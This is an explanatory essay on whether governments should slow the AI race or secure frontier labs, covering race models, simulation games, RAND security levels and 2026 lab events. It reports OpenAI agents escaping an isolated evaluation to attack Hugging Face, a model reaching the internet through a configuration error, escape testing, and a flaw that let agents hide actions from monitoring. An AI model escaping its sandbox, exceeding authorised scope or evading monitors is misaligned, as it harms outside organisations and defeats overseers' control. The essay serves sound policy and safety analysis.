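# Should governments slow the AI race or secure AI labs, and what stands in the way?

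## What an AI race is and what labs have to protect

The AI race is the competition among a small number of companies to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Many officials also regard it as a contest between the United States and China. Governments have three reasons to step in. A foreign state might steal what the leading companies have built, rivals might copy it without breaking in, and the companies might make their systems more powerful faster than anyone can make them safe. The United States, where most of the leading companies are, has no comprehensive law on any of these risks.

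### How a lab makes a model

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind are the best-known American examples, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are among their Chinese competitors. A model begins as a very large network of numbers with no useful content. In the first stage, called pretraining, software runs enormous quantities of text through the network, has it predict each next word, and adjusts the numbers slightly after every guess to improve later ones. This is the slowest and most expensive stage, as UA.News explained in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and it gives the model its basic abilities. In later stages, the model works through conversations, coding problems and research tasks, and training reinforces whatever succeeded.

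The resulting numbers are the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without the company's permission or the safeguards around the public version. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, emphasized in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his book-length 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, that years of work and billions in spending end up as "a large file on a computer".

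Compute is the computing power that labs use to train and run models, mostly specialised chips in data centres. Anthropic calls access to these chips the most important ingredient in AI development. The amount of compute used for training is growing steeply. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations to train and GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25, nearly seventy times as many. Compute is physical and countable, so it is an obvious thing for governments to regulate. The US government restricts exports of the best chips to China. A bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

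Algorithmic secrets, which are harder to count, are unpublished knowledge of how to train better models, such as which data to use, which methods work, and which shortcuts save compute. Some of that knowledge is in code and documents, but much of it is in people's heads, so it can leak without anyone stealing a file. Aschenbrenner compares labs with quantitative trading firms, whose staff told him that an hour's conversation could give away the firm's whole advantage.

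He also tries to put a value on the secrets. He estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. At that rate, two years of well-kept secrets would be worth as much as having ten times the compute, and four years as much as having a hundred times. This assumes that the rival discovers nothing itself in the meantime, so these figures are better read as upper limits. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Chinese labs have made notable efficiency discoveries of their own, even if American labs have made more.

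Stolen secrets also stay useful for longer than stolen weights. The weights give a thief one finished model, which becomes outdated, while the secrets help with every model he trains afterwards. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought the weights of GPT-4 would do little for China without the methods used to build it, and he considered the secrets more urgent to protect. He expected the weights to become more urgent once a model could do AI research itself, because a thief would then get both the results of past research and a model that could do more.

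### Training, internal use and release

Before releasing a finished model, a company's staff test it and use it internally, often to help build the next one. This stage can last months. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, according to a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. After release, customers usually send requests to the model through an app or a programming interface (an API), while the weights stay on the company's servers. Some developers also publish the weights, and their models are then called open-weight models.

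Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. Whoever does this needs access only to the original model's answers, not its weights.

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems build better successors with little or no human involvement. Each generation would speed up work on the next, so progress could accelerate beyond the pace human researchers set.

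Which of these dangers apply depends on the stage a model has reached. Spies can try to steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, even if the public hasn't heard of the model. Outsiders can distill a model only once they can use it. Recursive self-improvement would happen mostly in internal use, where customers and regulators see least. For this reason, ChinaTalk distinguishes between two policies that news reports often confuse. A release delay keeps a finished model from the public while development continues. A development slowdown, which its advocates often call "pacing", makes capabilities grow more slowly, for instance by limiting compute or the use of AI to automate AI research.

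### Two races

A competition becomes a race, in the sense that worries policymakers, when each developer gains by being first and so comes under pressure to spend less time on safety or security. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a security measure that slows research by 10%. A lab that adopts it alone falls behind its competitors, but if every lab adopts it, their order stays the same and all of them are better protected. He calls this a tragedy of the commons, and the textbook remedy is a rule that binds everyone.

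Competition can also push companies toward responsible practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, which then take an interest in it. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he runs Anthropic, which profits from this reputation. He concedes that the race to the bottom is real and that a safety-minded company at the front of the field also speeds the field up.

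The textbook remedy, a law that binds every competitor, is not available between the United States and China. Congress can bind both OpenAI and Anthropic, but no legislature has authority over both OpenAI and DeepSeek. A 10% delay that leaves American labs in the same position relative to each other could still shrink their lead over Chinese labs, measured as the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. A ChinaTalk article cites an estimate from the research group Epoch that the lead averages about seven months, counting from public release. The article suggests adding two more because American labs keep their best models in-house for longer. On security, Aschenbrenner argues that moving at 90% of full speed and keeping the secrets is better than moving at full speed and having everything stolen. His argument does not directly apply to a slowdown, which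 gives up speed without protecting any secrets.

Some critics think talk of a national race adds to the danger. *Against Aschenbrenner*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2024, argues that by treating AI as a matter of national defence, Aschenbrenner's essay makes the dangerous world he warns about more likely. The objection is persuasive about governments, which do arm in response to one another's language, but weaker about companies. Chinese developers have commercial reasons to chase American models, however officials in Washington describe the competition.

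### Three aims and the means to pursue them

Protecting labs from theft means guarding model weights and algorithmic secrets against hackers, spies and disloyal staff. The work happens inside the company and involves isolating computers, running background checks and limiting who knows what. RAND, an American research organisation, grades this protection from SL1, which is enough to protect against amateurs, to SL5, which is enough to protect against the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

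A paying customer can distill a model by training another model on its outputs, so even perfect protection against theft would leave a lab exposed to copying. Labs can defend against distillation by checking users' identities, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, and hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning.

Slowing development restrains the lab itself. It addresses the fear that even a well-guarded company might build something it cannot control. A lab could reach SL5 without slowing down, or halve its pace and still leak everything it knew.

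Slowing the race and securing labs affect each other. Aschenbrenner wants security largely because it would give labs more time. He argues that a lead of one to two years leaves room to get safety right, while a lead of one to two months does not. Labs can also slow down to improve security. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, partly to better protect its weights.

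Governments can pursue any of the three with light or heavy means. At the lightest end, companies act alone or sign voluntary agreements, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Outsiders have trouble verifying such commitments. The newsletter Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its training run or will see the day the run starts. But it acknowledges that the company had already disclosed a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's, are one attempt to make verification easier.

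The next measures are testing by a public body, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and laws that require developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. California and New York have passed such disclosure laws, which don't otherwise restrict what companies do. Governments can go further by making security a condition of their contracts.

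Licensing-style rules go further still. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them with aviation safety rules, since a model that failed its tests would be kept off the market or withdrawn from it. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that included a similar power, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also override state AI laws (preemption). The most extreme options are direct orders to stop training and nationalisation.

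Laissez-faire policy leaves the pace and security of AI development to the companies, without binding rules. A government can take this approach to its own labs and still restrict chip exports to a rival. It was the default for some years. Amodei now argues against it, but thinks it was understandable when AI looked like another consumer app and nobody knew what form the risks would take, so early rules might have missed them. The White House still leans toward this approach. In March 2026 it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", Broadband Breakfast reported.

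### Where the idea of state action came from

Two texts did much to bring the case for state involvement to a wide audience. Aschenbrenner published the first, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. He predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people, by about 2027, and argued that labs with the security of ordinary start-ups would in effect be building it for the Chinese Communist Party. He thought companies could fix basic security problems themselves but would need the government to withstand the full effort of a major state, because only a government can vet employees intensively, threaten prison for leaks and draw on its intelligence agencies' experience. His strongest claim, that anything short of a government project would probably fail to protect the technology if China made stealing it a top priority, comes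 from one security expert whom he does not name.

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's essay based its claim of imminent AGI on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The urgency of Aschenbrenner's programme depends on AGI arriving soon, but the case for guarding valuable files from spies depends on it much less.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario that describes the future month by month. It draws on trend extrapolation and about 25 tabletop exercises. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, races domestic competitors and China, and uses its best models for AI research. *AI 2027* expresses the resulting speedup as a multiplier. At 1.5, a week of research with AI yields as much progress in training methods as a week and a half without it. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026. By January 2027, a model named Agent-2 has raised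 the multiplier to 3, and OpenBrain keeps the model in-house.

A thief who took Agent-2 would get the same acceleration, which is why the government gets involved. OpenBrain shows the model to defence and security officials. A memo gives the President options from business as usual to nationalisation, and he settles for extra security requirements in the company's defence contract. These come too late to stop Chinese agents from stealing the weights in February. The White House then places military and intelligence personnel on OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on the Chinese project, with little effect. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the government stops short of full nationalisation and pushes the companies into something like the position of defence contractors. Vice President JD Vance later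 said in an interview that he had read the scenario.

*Situational Awareness* is an argument and *AI 2027* a forecast, and neither is evidence that a theft has happened. *AI 2027* says its forecast becomes substantially more uncertain after 2026 and that events might plausibly run five times slower or faster. Its team has since judged the forecast's pace too quick. In July 2025 they made their median date for a "superhuman coder" a year and a half later, though they kept 2027 as a serious possibility. A superhuman coder is an AI that does any coding task as well as a lab's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. In November they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, with medians somewhat later.

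The scenario was closer on the gap between the two countries. It has China's leading lab about six months behind in mid-2026, while Epoch puts the average gap at seven months. Aschenbrenner had expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and had warned that key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months. Such leaks could explain a seven-month gap, but so could equally distillation, published research and gossip at parties, which ChinaTalk lists among the ways Chinese labs keep up. The size of the gap therefore can't show how much anyone stole.

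### The position in early December 2026

The newest frontier model is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #197*. The previous issue, *AI #196*, reported that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem. Anthropic has embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has agreed to some form of them. On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, announced a training delay at the company in an essay that also called for binding federal law, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Congress has not passed such a law, and states are writing their own rules in its absence, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections and take control in January.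 *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), reports that Democratic Representative Lori Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, and may go ahead without her Republican co-author.

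## Deciding whether the state should intervene at all

A government that leaves AI companies alone relies on them to slow down when their models become dangerous. Economists and philosophers have modeled races mathematically to work out when companies would slow down. Other researchers have had people play such races against one another, and the companies' conduct in 2026 provided some evidence.

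### Why a careful lab may lose

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works. The losers' precautions do not affect the risk.

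A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is enmity. Teams don't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The extra risk matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n* when there are *n* teams. Gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), and teams choose full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With μ at 1 and strong enmity (*e* = 1), the risk of disaster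 is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five. A higher μ also lowers the risk, because skill then counts for more and corner-cutting for less.

Knowing more about capabilities usually raises the risk. For two bitter rivals with μ at 2, the formulas give a risk of zero if neither knows any team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to go faster, and a leader that can see a rival close behind does the same to stay in front. But when enmity and μ are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Extra competitors can also reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams cut precautions and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger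 field. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, but with μ at 2 it raises the risk from 19% to 44%.

These percentages come from assumptions, not data, so only their direction is useful to a government. Later theory mostly agrees on the effect of the number of competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a more fragmented industry shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

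### When a rule has to be compulsory

An invented example with two labs helps distinguish when a government must compel labs to take care from when it need only reassure them. The lab that wins the race gets 1, unless it causes a disaster, in which case both labs get 0. Each lab wins half the time if both take care or both skip it, but if only one skips it, that lab wins 80% of the time. The winner causes a disaster 5% of the time if it took care and 20% of the time if it didn't. The table shows a lab's average payoff in two versions of the example. In the first, the loser gets nothing, and in the second, it gets 0.8 as long as the winner doesn't cause a disaster.

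| This lab | Its rival | Loser gets 0 | Loser gets 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes care | Takes care | 0.475 | 0.855 |
| Skips care | Takes care | 0.64 | 0.792 |
| Skips care | Skips care | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Takes care | Skips care | 0.19 | 0.702 |

If the loser gets nothing, two careful labs do better than two careless ones, with a payoff of 0.475 each rather than 0.40. But whatever its rival does, a lab can raise its own payoff by skipping care, from 0.475 to 0.64 if the rival is careful and from 0.19 to 0.40 if the rival is careless. A mutual promise to take care would fail because each lab would gain by breaking it, and an inspector who could only report the breach wouldn't change that.

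A large enough penalty for skipping care would change the labs' behavior. Once it exceeds 0.165, a lab no longer gains by cheating on a careful rival, so two labs that trust each other will both take care. Above 0.21, a lab does better by taking care even if its rival doesn't, so trust is no longer necessary. With a penalty of only 0.10, both labs still skip care, and each one's payoff falls from 0.40 to 0.30.

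If the loser gets 0.8, a lab does best by matching its rival. When the rival takes care, a lab gets 0.855 by taking care too and 0.792 by skipping it. When the rival skips care, a lab does slightly better by also skipping it (0.72 against 0.702). Both labs would prefer that both take care, and neither would then have a reason to cheat. Doubt about each other could still stop them, but it would have to be serious, because taking care is the better bet as soon as a lab thinks there is more than a 22% chance that its rival will do the same. An outside assessor who could vouch for both labs would be enough to remove that doubt, without any penalty for skipping care.

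With the other numbers unchanged, assurance begins to work when the loser gets about 0.58. Above 0.875, a lab would take care even if it knew its rival would not. The case for compulsion therefore depends heavily on how much a losing lab keeps. Today it keeps a good deal, since companies that fall behind still sell their models and often catch up. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei saying that leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Recursive self-improvement could change this if it gave the first company to achieve it a permanent lead. A lab that expects that outcome will behave as if the loser gets nothing, whether or not it is right.

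Governments could also try to change the prizes. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing models largely assume the winner takes all, and mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposal to share extraordinary AI profits more broadly. In the invented example, if the winner had to give half its prize to the public and the losing lab still got nothing, every payoff in that column would halve and skipping care would remain the better choice. A fixed penalty would weigh more against the smaller prize, but for assurance to be sufficient, some of the gains would have to go to the losing lab.

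### Races that last for years

In both models so far, each lab makes a single choice, but real labs can speed up, slow down and watch one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop their capabilities, from zero to a maximum speed. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of safety research, rises at a constant rate slower than that maximum. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk doesn't shrink as the firm moves further above it.

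Fudenberg and Koh mainly study equilibria in which firms respond to the current state of the race. Among these, only racing is possible when the risk is low, either racing or pacing is possible when it is intermediate, and only pacing is possible when it is high. Faster safety progress and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain. Under the pacing strategy, when one firm is ahead, the follower races to catch up while the leader stops at a distance of its choosing above the threshold and waits.

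Two firms that start level at the safety threshold prefer racing forever to pacing forever as long as the effective yearly hazard is below the extra profit growth from racing. If racing raised both firms' profits by 10% a year and pacing raised them by 5%, the firms would prefer to race until the hazard reached roughly 5% a year, even if they could sign a binding agreement with each other. The public would hardly accept a 5% yearly chance of catastrophe in exchange for five points of profit growth. Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as lost profit, and they note that firms that also cared about society's losses would pace more readily.

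The state has a reason to intervene even without rivalry between labs, because a monopolist could still take risks that benefit only its shareholders. Assurance between labs would not prevent this, because the people exposed to those risks are not party to the deal.

The two models appear to conflict on transparency. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams that know more about one another usually take more risk. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, since a firm that can conceal its progress for longer can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because teams in the first model choose only once and can use the information to judge how much to gamble, while firms in the second keep adjusting and can also use it to catch a rival cheating. Frontier labs release new models every few months, so the second model fits them better,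 which is a reason to let outsiders see what labs hold internally. The first model's result would become more relevant near a decisive finish, when there might be no later round in which to respond.

### What people do in simulated races

Models assume that players calculate, while *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what people did in 43 sessions of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play two governments and two technology companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, every team commits to two policy actions and divides its research effort between projects before knowing the others' choices. Teams can keep their moves secret, and a facilitator then works out the results. The most advanced systems in the game would change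 society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a dice roll typically helps decide whether they are safe.

In the observed games, company teams almost always ended up racing when research was public. They spent much of their time telling governments that safety was important, but often neglected it in their own research. No team in any game delayed deploying its most advanced system because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this option in almost every game. In a few games, players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one well-resourced party secretly broke the agreement. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Games tended to end better when governments coordinated, or when players paused before reaching the most advanced systems. Governments usually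 brought about cooperation, either by nationalising companies or by partnering with them.

This is weak evidence about real executives. The three facilitators helped design the game, ruled on the moves and wrote up the results, and they had completed report forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The players were mostly young, educated Europeans and North Americans. Many worked on AI or its risks, or were training to, which makes their refusal to delay more striking. But they had no real company, customers or lives to lose, and a game that ends around deployment gives a team little reason to wait. The facilitators also report that government teams reacted too slowly, but they had designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which partly guaranteed that result.

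In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran a more controlled test with 338 participants in pairs. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which advanced one step, and unsafe development, which advanced one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices added to the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

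Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices. In the two fullest statistical models, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to choose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two models. The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them. Because the setback fell only on the player who took the risk, the experiment tested how people respond to competition, not whether they would endanger others to win.

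If the pattern of copying an opponent's last move holds, it is mildly encouraging for voluntary measures, because people who do this behave like the labs in the invented example that only need assurance. But they will also copy an opponent who starts by not cooperating.

### How the companies behaved in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation and were supposed to be isolated. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

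Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's precautions, but it was harmed when they failed. After a broader review of its models' activity, OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That number doesn't measure how much damage the agents did, but it is large enough to make harm to outsiders more than a theoretical concern.

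OpenAI responded with restraint. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on tasks that could execute code or reach the internet, then gradually restored access. It also paused reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it did smaller ones. OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research, and its new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. A second reason for the pause was early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might cross OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

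OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This pause covered training of its most capable models and lasted 11 days, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments. Some reached the live internet, and OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after fixing the weaknesses they had used. The company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). By early December, GPT-6.2 Astra was the newest frontier model, so OpenAI had held back one version without losing its lead.

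These decisions count against the claim that competitive pressure makes restraint impossible, but they were narrow. Both pauses followed an escape and ended within about two weeks, and OpenAI chose when to end them. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later described further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times noted that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

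Companies may not keep promises they make in advance. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous models. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to the behaviour Fudenberg and Koh describe, where the leader can wait and the follower races. In a close race, there may be no company with a significant lead, so the condition for pausing may not be met when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

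Anthropic later delayed training its next model, and Mathur reports that no safety incident had prompted the decision. So a company can hold back without a safety incident or a law to prompt it. But neither company has shown that it would keep doing so for months while a rival pressed ahead. Amodei still considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

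### The case for leaving the companies alone

Even if companies won't restrain themselves enough, a government could make matters worse by intervening. Amodei, who now favours binding rules, describes two old objections to regulating a new technology. One, from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated economic trade-offs, so their rules can be burdensome and ineffective. In the invented example, an official who underestimated the advantage of cutting corners might set the penalty at 0.10, and the labs would accept it and go on skipping care. To choose the right figure, the official would need to know the odds, which even the labs don't know.

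The usual reply is that officials can start by using disclosure rules and independent testing to gather information, and give orders only once they know enough. The events at OpenAI support that reply, because the company had also overestimated its own safeguards and outside reviewers found flaws in them. Regulators may know less than a lab about how to train a model, but they can still require the lab to admit people who can check its safeguards. The objection remains strong against rules that dictate technical methods, because those rules could be out of date before they took effect.

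The other objection is to making rules early, when a technology's effects are hard to foresee. The difficulty is that by the time the effects are clear, they are no longer easy to manage, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Amodei excuses the hands-off policy of 2023 and 2024 because the effects were hard to foresee. His company supported disclosure laws in the meantime, then binding rules once he thought the risks had become clear.

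Waiting worked fairly well for cyber risks, because the Hugging Face breach gave people a warning they could learn from. It would work badly for any danger whose first clear sign was a catastrophe. A legislature can partly avoid choosing between acting early and waiting by passing rules that tighten when tests show a dangerous ability, though it still has to guess which abilities to test for. Rules written after one incident may also prevent only that kind of incident.

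If AI speeds up medical research, a year's delay also means that some people die of diseases that a later treatment would have cured. Amodei went into AI hoping for such treatments, and he gives AI's great benefits as one of his reasons against a halt. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much risk it removes. In the invented example, universal care raises the chance of a safe outcome from 80% to 95%, so it is worthwhile unless the delay destroys more than about 16% of the benefits. For someone who discounts the future by 5% a year, that is a delay of about three and a half years. If care only raised the chance from 98% to 99%, the same person should accept no more than about two and a half months. People who agree on the value of new medicines can therefore disagree about a slowdown because they disagree about the danger. The calculation counts a disaster only as the loss of AI's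 benefits, so anyone who thinks a disaster could also kill people on a large scale should accept a longer delay.

Critics also suspect the motives of the companies that ask for rules. Fudenberg and Koh cite Doctorow and Horowitz among those who warn that intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. The suspicion is reasonable, since Amodei's call to slow down soon drew support from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, all of whom would gain if compliance costs kept newcomers out. But if, as race theory suggests, fewer competitors usually means less risk, a rule that shuts out newcomers may both improve safety and enrich the incumbents.

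More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, so the demand doesn't come only from established AI companies. Lawmakers can limit the harm to competition by exempting small developers and putting the heaviest duties on the companies with the most capable models. This protects start-ups well below the frontier but does less for a new company that wants to challenge the leaders, which would have to meet the same requirements with less money. Some loss of competition may be unavoidable under strict rules.

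The last objection is that the state could misuse its power to intervene. A government that can halt a company's training can threaten to do so for other ends, such as punishing a critic or obtaining technology it wants. In quite a few games of Intelligence Rising, players on American company teams agreed to develop autonomous weapons for the government in return for resources or favourable policy. It is easy to imagine a real administration striking a similar bargain with a lab that needs its permission to operate.

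Leaving the companies alone would not remove this danger, because a government is already a large customer and controls chip exports. It would also leave decisions that affect everyone to a few executives whom voters cannot dismiss. Courts can restrain officials if the law sets narrow grounds for intervention and requires written reasons. Companies need more protection from a power to halt training than from a duty to admit independent evaluators, because the power gives an administration much more to bargain with. A legislature concerned about both the race and the abuse of state power has good reason to impose the duty first and attach stricter conditions to the power to halt training.

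## Assessing how well labs are protected against theft

A lab that has never lost anything may never have faced a serious attacker, so a clean record is weak evidence of good security. Outside evaluators who gain access to a lab therefore start by deciding which attackers matter. They then list the ways each could reach the target and assess whether the lab's defences would stop them.

### RAND's scale for model weights

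*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, May 2024) applied this method to frontier labs. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security, 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. They then listed 38 routes to a model's weights. A route qualified if it had worked against real systems, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. Outsiders can't check those cases, but only a few of the most advanced routes depend on them.

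The routes fall into nine groups. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, obtaining passwords, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are weaknesses particular to AI systems, including distillation; eavesdropping and attacks on isolated networks; physical intrusion; attacks through suppliers; and the use of people whom an attacker has bribed, blackmailed or planted. Strength against one route doesn't make up for weakness against another, so a lab with excellent software defences could still lose its weights through a forgotten, poorly guarded copy. An evaluator would therefore begin by finding every copy, including those used for training, research, internal work or serving customers, and those installed on another organisation's premises.

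The experts scored how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, assuming the target was an average technology company with only basic protection. RAND calls the results a rough centre of expert opinion, not an exact average. The experts largely agreed about hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about spies, suppliers, physical intrusion and the most capable states. The experts rated eight routes as probably feasible only for states.

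RAND then matched a security level to each class of attacker. The levels are cumulative, so the last column lists only examples of what each level adds.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Scale of the operation | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor logins, access controls |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
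| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal staff | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or one insider | Tight limits on access, software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Critical protections built into hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network |

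A lab at SL1 should be safe from a hobbyist who tries the same attack on thousands of companies. At SL2 it should also withstand a freelance hacker who will spend a few weeks on it before moving on to an easier target. SL2 does not cover the lab's own employees, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a lab at that level. SL3 adds protection against disgruntled engineers and major criminal groups. SL4 and SL5 can involve the same attacker, but differ in how much effort it puts into stealing the weights. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but they reserve their largest efforts for a handful of targets.

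RAND defines each security level by the attackers a lab can stop, and offers its lists of measures as a benchmark rather than a compliance standard. A lab could adopt every measure on the SL3 list and still lose its weights to a criminal group. Partly for this reason, the lists include trial attacks. At SL3, a well-funded outside team gets access to the lab's designs and code and tests what an insider could do. At SL4, testers repeatedly try to extract the weights.

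The higher levels also require more layers of defence, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold if the others fail. If an attacker had, for example, a one-in-five chance of getting through any one layer, two layers would let through 4% of attempts and four layers 0.16%. These figures assume the layers are independent, so an evaluator should look for anything that could let an attacker through several at once, such as an administrator's account. The risk also grows with repeated attempts. A lab that stops 95% of serious attempts has about a 40% chance of losing its weights by the tenth.

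Experts agree least about which measures work at SL4 and SL5, the top of the scale. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a priority operation by a top state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. This disagreement matters for policy because most arguments for state involvement are about SL4 and SL5.

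### Why secrets are harder to guard than weights

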